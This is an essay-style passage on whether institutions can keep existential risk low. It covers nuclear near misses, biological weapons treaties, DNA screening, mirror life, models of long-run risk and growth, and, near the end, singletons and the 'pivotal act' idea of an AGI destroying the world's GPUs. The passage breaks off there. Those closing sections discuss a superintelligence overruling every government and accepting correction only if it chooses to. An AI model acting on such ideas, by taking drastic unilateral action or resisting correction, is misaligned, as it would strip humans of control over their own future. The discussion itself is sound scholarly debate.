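During the Cuban missile crisis, on 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. The destroyers' crews did not know it had a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and the heat inside was almost unbearable. According to one officer on board, the captain thought war might have started and told his crew to prepare the torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain came close to firing. Kennedy's advisers also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against the invasion that some advisers recommended.

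On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because a real attack would involve far more missiles and radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not have launched a counterattack himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, so it is an exaggeration to say he alone prevented a war.

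Six weeks later, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some of their aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. A 1990 American government review judged that the danger had been serious. Some historians who have studied records from the Soviet side doubt that leaders in Moscow ever expected an attack.

Each incident can support either worry or confidence about the risk of nuclear war. The decision came close to depending on one tired officer, which is a reason to worry. A more confident reader would reply that several people had to make a mistake before a war could start, and one of them didn't. If three people each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly believing an alarm, and their errors were independent, all three would believe only one false alarm in a thousand. But errors are not independent in a crisis, because the fear that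 makes one officer expect an attack also affects the officers above him.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to new institutions. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty, with Britain, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance, so cheating was difficult. The direct line gave leaders a way to clear up misunderstandings, but it could not prevent false alarms, such as a satellite warning system registering sunlight as a missile.

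### Institutions, deterrence or luck?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but a single record of about 80 years may be weak evidence that the annual risk is very low. The table is based on the assumption that the annual chance of nuclear war is constant.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
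| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record of avoiding nuclear war is good evidence against an annual risk of 5 percent. But that record is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent, so it barely helps distinguish a fairly safe world from one that will probably have a nuclear war within a century. The true risk has surely varied too, and a decade without a crisis is little evidence of how the next crisis will end. The argument that people should hurry to build advanced AI to escape the nuclear age depends on a high estimate of the risk, and this record does not support one, though it does not rule one out.

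Deterrence plausibly explains why no nuclear-armed state has deliberately attacked another with nuclear weapons. Such states have fought each other directly only in limited clashes, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan in 1999. But deterrence by the opponent cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or why the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan. Both lost to opponents that had no nuclear weapons. Many scholars credit a norm, the "nuclear taboo", that makes using these weapons shameful and politically damaging. Fear of the other superpower may also have contributed.

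Deterrence also creates part of the danger. A state that fears a surprise attack keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes, which leaves little time to recognise a false alarm. Institutions can reduce this danger through direct lines between governments, advance notice of missile tests and limits on the most threatening weapons, but they cannot remove it while the missiles remain ready.

All three explanations are probably partly right, but nobody can say how much each contributed. The hotline, the treaties, the taboo and the threat of retaliation all existed at the same time, so historians cannot compare the Cold War with one in which any of them was missing. Luck is especially hard to measure, because a near miss may show that the safeguards nearly failed or that they worked. The evidence does not justify confidence either that institutions have kept the peace or that only luck has.

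### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, make or keep biological weapons. States began signing it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. The ban applies to every member, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets some members keep nuclear weapons. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, notes that the convention covers 189 countries but has no independent body of inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

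Inspecting for biological weapons would be hard even if every government wanted it. Inspectors can keep count of plutonium because making it requires a reactor, but a laboratory could destroy its stock of bacteria before an inspection and regrow it from a single vial in days. The equipment is also much the same as that used to make vaccines, so finding it is little evidence of a weapons program.

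The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three states that kept its official copies. Soon after signing, it secretly began to greatly expand its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made drugs and vaccines for civilians. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Jebari and Adler cite an estimate that it could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox. They consider the programme an example of how great powers neglect safety when they fear falling behind a rival.

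In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory, but some respected Western scientists thought the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been at the time. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line.

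The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became known only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its laboratories, but the visits ended within a few years, and foreign inspectors have never seen its main military biological laboratories.

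From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) negotiated an inspection system. The United States rejected the result, arguing that it would miss determined cheats and expose drug companies' secrets. A new group has worked since 2022 to strengthen the convention, and compliance and verification are among its seven topics. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, delegates at the group's August 2026 session made progress on a way to review new science but remained divided over exports. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse dangerous sales. They had five days of negotiation left before they had to report to a conference in 2027.

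It is hard to show that the Biological Weapons Convention changed much. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. No government now openly claims a right to them, and that norm may discourage countries from starting programmes. But the ban may have made cheating more attractive to the Soviet Union, because it promised an advantage over rivals that complied.

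### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

Countries can also protect themselves against an engineered disease without knowing who made it, if they can recognise it and produce vaccines quickly. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025, is partly meant to help them do this. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it does not let WHO impose lockdowns or vaccination on any country, and it does not set up laboratory inspections.

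The agreement is also not yet in force. Members postponed their hardest disagreement to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", and Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, explains that the agreement cannot operate without the annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in return for access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their pandemic products available to WHO as they produce them, at least half of that as a donation.

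This dispute is older than Covid-19. Around the beginning of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. African countries now insist that access and benefits are equally important. They propose that each country or region keep control of its samples and data, and that manufacturers get access only after signing a contract to share the benefits. Their opponents worry about delay, and some argue that companies may get the genetic sequences elsewhere. According to Cullinan, Pakistan replies that countries will share faster if they can see what they get in return.

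Negotiators also disagree about basic terms. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced an agreement, although negotiators described clear progress in November. Three more rounds will follow between January and March. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), members aim to finish by May 2027, two years after they adopted the main agreement. Enough countries will still have to ratify the agreement after that.

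So far, the agreement has changed little in practice. The delay stems partly from poor countries' experience of relying on charity in a pandemic, not just from a lack of goodwill. But a new pathogen could spread around the world in a small fraction of the time governments have spent on the annex.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus could do the same, so many companies check customers' identities and compare orders with a list of worrying sequences. They began doing this voluntarily, but on 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. The policy will take full effect in October 2027.

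According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. A government agency will test the screening systems and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years.

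The tests matter because actual screening can be very different from what written policies describe. In an experiment approved by the FBI, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

The new policy does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that responsible suppliers have to compete with them. Major American suppliers therefore support a law for the whole market. Each chamber of Congress has a bipartisan bill, but neither bill has become law.

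*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes goals for 2030 set by Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds protection against pandemics. The foundation wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent of suppliers screened and 90 percent of those recognised a dangerous order, they would catch about 72 percent of such orders placed at random, but none from a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen. The foundation therefore also wants to keep would-be attackers uncertain about which suppliers are lax.

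Screening could spread without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers would adopt American standards to keep their access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also developing measures. Screening is promising because it is cheap, only a fairly small number of companies need to do it, and inspectors can test whether they do. But it only makes one route to engineered disease harder, and a state with its own laboratories could avoid it altogether.

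### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Chemists can already make some molecules in the opposite form, and biologists may eventually be able to build a whole "mirror" bacterium from them. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, stresses that such organisms are still hypothetical.

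In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger mirror bacteria could pose, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. It could avoid starving even though much of the food around it would have the wrong shape, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. Scientists could also design a mirror bacterium to digest ordinary sugars.

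The scientists asked their colleagues not to create such organisms unless new evidence showed that they were safe. Some signatories, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal before any career, company or army depended on the technology.

There is still no binding international ban on mirror life and no system for checking what laboratories do. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes scientists who are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. It is difficult to decide which research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules are not alive and could make good medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, a molecular machine for making mirror proteins, would help produce these medicines but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Nobody can build a mirror cell yet, so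 the scientists' restraint has hardly been tested, and a single optimistic laboratory could break it.

### What the record says to sceptics

People who think human institutions are too unreliable to trust with humanity's survival can cite the Soviet biological programme. The Soviet government broke a promise for nearly two decades with the help of tens of thousands of people, and outsiders learned the scale of the programme only because someone defected. It would be reckless to rely on defectors to expose violations if a single violation could end humanity.

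But the same governments accepted close inspection of missiles and reactors. These are large, expensive and slow to build, so cheating is harder to hide and rivals usually have time to respond. Some writers therefore see nuclear inspections as a model for AI treaties. Inspection may not deserve all the credit, since governments accept it most readily when they already intend to comply. Even so, the record suggests that for each new danger, it is more useful to ask what its makers need that others can see than to ask whether institutions are reliable in general.

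Sceptics are right that these agreements do not last by themselves. New START ended when its two governments were no longer willing to keep talking. An agreement that lasts fifteen years can still be valuable if it gets people through a dangerous period or gives them time to develop a better defence. But it cannot provide permanent safety unless the parties keep renewing it, and nobody has yet found a way to make rival powers do that.

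## Can human institutions keep the risk low for centuries?

Institutions that hold existential risk constant only postpone the catastrophe. Jebari and Adler calculate that at Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk per century, a catastrophe within 1,000 years is 84 percent likely. If the risk halved every century instead, humanity would have about a 70 percent chance of never suffering one, because nearly all the danger would fall in the first few centuries.

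Existential risk can fall every century and still be too high for humanity to survive in the long run. Suppose the risk were 1 in 6 this century, 1 in 7 the next, then 1 in 8, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries would be 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × ... × (n + 4)/(n + 5), which equals 5/(n + 5). That is a third after ten centuries and less than 5 percent after a hundred, and it approaches zero as n grows. For lasting safety, the risk has to fall fast enough that the sum of the risks over all future centuries is finite.

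| Risk per century | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Chance of never suffering a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6, constant | 16% | 0% |
| 1 in 6, then 1 in 7, 1 in 8 and so on | 33% | 0% |
| 1 in 6, falling by a tenth each century | 31% | 17% |
| 1 in 6, halving each century | 70% | 70% |
| 1 in 100, constant | 90% | 0% |
| 1 in 100, falling by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% |

The last row is Ord's own example of existential security. *What is existential security*, a post that collects his writing on the idea, explains that people must first get out of immediate danger and also build safeguards that protect humanity over the long term. Ord compares the total risk to a budget that humanity can spend only once and must share among all future generations.

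He thinks people could keep lowering the risk without working harder every century, because knowledge about the dangers accumulates and an institution founded in one century can still be useful in the next. New dangers may also stop appearing if technology reaches a limit. The post adds that a constant risk would be acceptable if it were tiny. At 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be only about 1 percent.

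### What a safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad uses similar arithmetic in *High risk, low reward* to work out how valuable it is to reduce existential risk. His simplest model, which his earlier draft, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of all these centuries gives the expected value of the future:

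V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, and later risks stay the same. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries of value, counting this one, so raising its chance of survival by two percentage points adds a tenth of a century of expected value. If the risk were 2 percent in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, but humanity could expect 50 centuries of value if it survived, so the gain would be the same. In this model, a person who thinks the risk is high has no more reason to cut it by a tenth than a person who thinks it is low.

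Lasting institutions would do better, though less than one might expect. Cutting a 20 percent risk by 10 percent in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90 percent in every century is worth 45 centuries. A gain of 45 centuries would be enormous by ordinary standards, but the philosophers Thorstad is arguing against have in mind millions of centuries or more. They think reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than, say, fighting poverty. Thorstad accepts that the world may spend too little on reducing these risks.

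The value becomes much larger if the "time of perils" hypothesis is true and the present danger is temporary. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, with risk r in each, and the risk in every later century is s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f·r·(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹·v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the value gained during the dangerous period and is never more than one century. The second comes from the better chance of reaching the safe period and can be very large. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20 percent.

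| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century peril followed by a risk of 0.1 percent. His formula and table give 16, and the larger figure belongs to a later risk of 0.01 percent.)

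Humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving the period of high risk if it lasts two centuries, but only about a 1 in 70,000 chance if it lasts 50. In the longer case, making this century safer barely improves those odds. A temporary treaty can therefore be highly valuable only if something much more permanent soon replaces it.

### Wisdom, patience and unity

New technology has caused most of the danger, and future technology will be more powerful, so people need a reason to expect the risk to end rather than keep rising. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom. He compares humanity to a young person who could mature by acquiring "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity.

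Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall in risk. Governments have appointed commissioners for future generations, and some have held citizens' assemblies on long-term problems. These measures have made politics somewhat more patient, but voters would probably reject a government far more patient than they are. This objection is weaker if people have selfish reasons to pay for safety, as they do in the Charles Jones model that Andrew Leigh cites.

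Thorstad's objection to unity is more precise. A state that cares only about its own citizens ignores the benefits of its safety measures to everyone else. If it has 5 percent of the world's population, it counts a twentieth of the total benefit, so uniting the world would make safety at most twenty times as important to it. Thorstad considers this far too little, since cutting the risk from 20 percent to 0.01 percent is a 2,000-fold reduction. He says many countries have at least 5 percent of the world's people, but only India and China do, and for a small country the factor would be much larger than twenty. However, small countries do not have most of the dangerous weapons and laboratories, so this correction does not weaken his objection much.

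Settling other planets would not end the danger soon either. It would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 for the next century. Someone who could kill everyone on Earth with an engineered disease could probably also get it to Mars.

In a 2022 draft, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis probably false. In the published paper, he claims only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. He does not assess one of the main arguments, which is that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single agent able to manage existential risks. He mentions this argument in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. His doubts therefore apply mainly to the ways humans might reduce the risk themselves.

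Some of those routes do not require people to become better or wiser first. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His reasons include shared defences, such as cheap devices that detect and kill pathogens everywhere and local factories that could restart production after a disaster. But his forecast also relies on aligned AI to block misaligned AI and on AI police to enforce treaties, not on human institutions alone.

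### A world system of governance

Jebari and Adler think Thorstad has misunderstood how unity would make the world safer. He calculates the benefit of having a government that cares about more people, but they expect unity to help by removing its members' reasons to threaten one another.

If two rivals in an arms race trust a common authority to settle their disputes, neither needs weapons it wanted only because the other might build them, even if neither cares any more about the other's citizens than before. The danger can then fall by far more than twentyfold. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and have fought none since they put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in the 1950s. American protection and fear of the Soviet Union also helped keep the peace.

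By a "world system of governance", Jebari and Adler mean global institutions that make war between states much less likely, have accepted authority to settle disputes, and greatly help countries to cooperate. This could be a world state or a close union of independent states. They expect it to reduce existential risk in several ways:

- Great powers would be less likely to fight the kind of war that could threaten extinction.
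- They would have less reason to rush dangerous technology, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.
- Global institutions could tax or penalise countries that leave the cost of safety to others.
- Countries could trust one another with risky but useful projects, such as asteroid deflection.
- Governments could spend some of their military budgets, which totalled $2.4 trillion in 2023, on safety instead.

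These mechanisms mostly concern states. In a peaceful world, a small group could still want to release an engineered disease, although governments would agree more easily on how to control laboratories. Jebari and Adler say that how far the risk would fall is hard to predict. They claim only that humanity would probably survive for centuries, perhaps millennia, and could use the time to find other ways to reduce the risk.

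They draw on three schools of thought about international relations to argue that such a system is likely to emerge. Realists think states compete for power because no authority above them can keep them safe. After 1945, some realists concluded that nuclear weapons had made this arrangement unworkable. James Burnham expected either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Daniel Deudney prefers a federal system, short of a world state, that would split control of the weapons among several authorities so that nobody could use them alone.

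Constructivists think that ideas, such as honour and status, also shape what states want. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and sometimes risk their safety for it. Those who do not get this recognition keep fighting for it, so he thinks no unequal arrangement is stable. He argues that only a world state could guarantee recognition to everyone, and guesses that one will exist within about 200 years.

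Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to strengthen one another until war becomes almost impossible, as it has within the European Union. Trade increases the economic damage war would do. International institutions are harder to set up than to maintain, so states tend to go on using them. Democracies rarely fight each other, so the spread of democracy would leave fewer countries likely to go to war.

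These schools support one another less than their shared conclusion suggests. If Wendt is right that only a world state is stable, the liberals' union would eventually break up. On Deudney's view, centralising control of the weapons is the wrong way to make people safe. The argument that a world system would last once it existed also rests on these theories, because no such system has ever existed.

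John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, rejects the conclusion. He argues that international institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and cannot change them, so no state that wants to stay independent will submit to such institutions. He also thinks that no state could conquer the world, because oceans make it too hard to control distant regions by force. Jebari and Adler reply that oceans matter less now that states have nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones, satellites and cyber weapons. But nuclear weapons are a greater obstacle to conquest than oceans, and a state that tried to unite the world by force might start the war that unity was meant to prevent. Jebari and Adler leave it to liberals to answer Mearsheimer's point about institutions, which matters more to anyone who hopes for a peaceful union.

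The timing is also uncertain. Jebari and Adler expect a world system within centuries rather than millennia, because international institutions have multiplied and trade has grown from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022. But two world wars and a depression reversed much of the trade growth of the decades before 1914. Institutions have also weakened recently. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the General Assembly in 2025 that the "pillars of peace and progress are buckling", according to the Policy Centre for the New South. Even if Wendt's guess of 200 years is right, Ord's rate of 1 in 6 per century would give a 31 percent chance of catastrophe before the world state arrived.

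### Will richer societies buy more safety?

Economists have suggested that growing wealth could end the time of perils. Aschenbrenner's draft *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) models an economy that produces ordinary goods, which increase existential risk, and safety goods, which reduce it. Safety goods include pollution controls, laboratory equipment and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The risk each year is proportional to Cᵋ/Hᵝ, where C is the total amount of ordinary goods, H is the total for safety goods, and ε and β measure how strongly each kind of good affects the risk.

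People in the model care mostly about their own lifetimes, but they still devote more resources to safety as they grow richer. Another car or holiday adds less to a life that already has plenty of them, while an extra year of that life becomes more valuable. At first, people are poor enough to accept new dangers for higher living standards, so the risk rises. Later they move workers and scientists into safety work, and the risk falls. Economists call this inverted U-shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found the same pattern in pollution.

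What happens in the long run depends on ε and β:

| Relative strength of the two effects | A fixed share of effort goes to safety | The share rises as people grow richer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goods are stronger | Risk falls towards zero | Risk falls towards zero |
| Ordinary goods are somewhat stronger | Risk keeps growing | Risk can fall towards zero |
| Ordinary goods are much stronger | Risk keeps growing | Catastrophe is certain |

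Aschenbrenner thinks the middle row is the most likely, because both safety efforts and man-made risk have increased over the past century. But he finds the bottom row "surprisingly possible". With a low estimate of research productivity, the bottom row applies if 1 percent more ordinary goods raises the risk by 0.75 percent and 1 percent more safety goods lowers it by less than 0.5 percent. Nobody has measured either number for existential risk.

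Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but makes two main criticisms. One is that the greatest dangers come from technology, not from how much people consume. Advances in biology make engineered diseases easier to create even if consumption doesn't grow. Safety research, such as work on deflecting asteroids, can also be dangerous, so moving scientists into it may not reduce the risk. His other criticism is that the model assumes society divides its resources optimally, which countries are unlikely to do when safety is a global public good.

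A later version answers the first criticism better than the second. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) assumes that the danger rises with the level of technology itself and that an imaginary planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. In the paper's main example, a society that becomes four times richer loses half as much welfare as before from giving up 10 percent of its consumption, so it becomes willing to give up more.

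If giving up 10 percent hurt a rich society as much as a poor one, the risk would fall roughly like the series 1 in 6, 1 in 7, 1 in 8, and catastrophe would still be certain eventually. Studies of how people save, work and invest mostly suggest that it would hurt the rich society less, though none of them measured willingness to pay for humanity's survival.

In an illustration by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that starts in 1949, the annual risk is about 0.1 percent today, peaks at a little under 0.2 percent in about 25 years, and then declines. Far in the future, it falls by about a third every century. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards in this scenario is about 65 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of the inputs to make the curve clear, so it is not a forecast, but it shows that a time of perils can end without anyone caring much about distant generations.

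The model also counts against freezing technology at a dangerous level, because existing dangers such as nuclear war would then continue indefinitely. In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero if some dangerous technology already exists. The case for growth is less clear when the danger comes from inventing something new, since people can avoid that danger by not inventing it. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argues that if risk is low now but would peak at a very high level, stopping may be safer than continuing through the peak.

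Real governments behave very differently from the imaginary planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or about one dollar in every 850,000 of world output. They think this figure greatly understates the effort because it omits the cost of regulations and of safety work with other purposes. But better accounting is unlikely to close the gap between Ord's figure and the 1 to 8 percent of GDP in Jones's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that bad enough policy could reverse their results.

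*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says the data seem consistent with the general prediction that societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer. But most safety that people buy, such as seat belts and clean water, protects the buyers and their neighbours. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also predicts that richer societies will reduce existential risk unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents them. One participant in a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argues that states will pay for dangerous weapons as long as they fear conquest, however rich they become. The United States and China are far richer than in 1950, and neither has given up its nuclear weapons. Wealth can make safety affordable, but countries still need institutions to stop their rivalry from cancelling out the benefit.

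### How long institutions last

Most institutions do not last for many centuries. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that an old empire was about as likely to collapse in any given year as a young one. At that rate, an empire has a 63 percent chance of lasting one century, a 26 percent chance of lasting three, and a 1 percent chance of lasting ten. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) found that the risk of collapse among more than 300 premodern states rose during their first two centuries and then levelled off.

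Modern institutions are too young for a fair comparison, but many have already failed. National constitutions written since 1789 have typically lasted about two decades. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the international organisations founded since 1815 no longer exist. Julia Gray (2018) judged that only about half of the international economic organisations she studied were fully active, while nearly two-fifths were "zombies" that still operated but made little progress towards their goals.

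Treaties vary widely in how long they last. New START lasted 15 years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, though any of them can still leave. Some of the oldest international organisations do work that every member wants done. European states founded a commission for shipping on the Rhine in 1815 and a union to connect their telegraph lines in 1865, and both still exist. Members gain little by cheating on a telegraph standard, so these bodies are poor evidence that an agreement to give up weapons could last as long.

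A closer comparison is the Dutch water boards, which maintain dikes against a danger that everyone behind them shares. The board of Rijnland dates from the thirteenth century and has outlasted several forms of government, though people are less likely to remember the boards that failed. In 1953 the sea broke through the dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and drowned more than 1,800 people. The Dutch then built much stronger defences, but after an extinction nobody would be left to do that.

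However, an institution does not have to last forever if another replaces it promptly. START I survived the dissolution of the Soviet Union, one of its two signatories, because Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed five months later to take over the Soviet obligations.

A rough calculation suggests that shortening the gaps between institutions can reduce risk more than making each institution last longer. Suppose existential risk is 1 in 6 per century without good institutions and 1 in 60 with them, and that each set of institutions lasts 220 years on average. If replacing them takes 50 years each time, the average risk is about 4.4 percent per century. Making the institutions last twice as long would reduce it to 3.2 percent, but cutting the gap to ten years would reduce it to 2.3 percent. These figures understate the risk because institutions often collapse during wars, when the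 danger is highest. Even so, plans for replacing a failed agency or treaty may reduce risk more than attempts to make it permanent.

Some protections outlast the institutions that created them. If NASA closed tomorrow, its catalogue of large asteroids would still be useful for decades, and smallpox would not return to nature if the World Health Organization dissolved. But an inspection system for weapons or laboratories protects people only while the inspectors keep working. Governments that cannot count on lasting for centuries therefore have a strong reason to build defences that will work without them while their agreements still hold.

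## Would one superintelligent agent protect humanity better than many institutions?

A superintelligence strong enough to overrule every government would be a singleton, a world order with one agency at the top, and would share many strengths and weaknesses with other singletons. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind. A good singleton could end arms races and prevent a race to colonise space, in which rivals might burn up the resources they were competing for. It could stop any one group from using a decisive technology against everyone else. It could also keep competition from gradually producing descendants whose lives nobody would want.

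The main drawback of a singleton is that if it goes bad, so does all of civilisation. Today a badly governed country falls behind its rivals, and its people can leave and can see that others live better. About 3 million East Germans went west before the Berlin Wall closed the border in 1961. Under a bad singleton, people would have nowhere to go and no other society to compare theirs with. Bostrom adds that a singleton might be bureaucratic and inefficient, and that an attempt to create one by force could start a war. A good singleton could reduce some of these dangers by keeping a variety of societies within it.

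A democratic world federation could have all these advantages too. A superintelligence would add speed, foresight and independence from human helpers. Every row of the table except the last assumes that the superintelligence is aligned.

| Test | One superintelligence | Many human institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Could respond in minutes | Can take years, as with the Pandemic Agreement |
| Foresight | Probably much better, though it could not know what nobody has measured | Experts disagree, but many groups look in different places |
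| Enforcement | Could stop any state or laboratory | Strong within many states, weak between them |
| Correction of errors | Only if it accepts correction | Slow, but voters, courts and rivals can force changes |
| Legitimacy | People might be unable to follow its reasons | Uneven, since many people never chose their government |
| If the design is wrong | The harm could be worldwide and permanent | The harm is usually local, but one failure could release a deadly pathogen |

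Whether one decision-maker is safer than many depends on the danger. Suppose each of ten states has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a pathogen that kills everyone. The chance that at least one does so is 65 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single authority with the same failure rate. Now suppose each government has a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. A single authority would have a 10 percent chance of subjecting all of humanity to tyranny, but the chance that all ten states would become tyrannies is one in ten billion. Real failures are not independent, but this is why fear of extinction tends to favour a single authority, while fear of tyranny tends to favour many.

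### The pivotal act

Some people want a powerful AI to end the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a "pivotal act". They argue that even if the first group to build an AGI aligns it, another group may later build an unaligned one that kills everyone, so the first group should use its AI to stop all the others.

Yudkowsky's usual example, which he deliberately chose to be frightening, is to destroy the world's GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI. A milder step, such as using AI to improve public debate, would not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. He thinks any act powerful enough to prevent this would require an AI that is dangerous unless aligned. Others who share his fears would prefer something less destructive. One proposal is to use AGI to make fast-running computer copies of the best human thinkers, which could watch AI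 projects and intervene only where necessary.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that unaligned AGI could cause extinction and that the world must stop dangerous projects. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he argues that AI companies should not plan to do this themselves, because the plan would cause harm long before anyone could carry it out:

- Other companies would fear sabotage, so they would race harder and take more risks.
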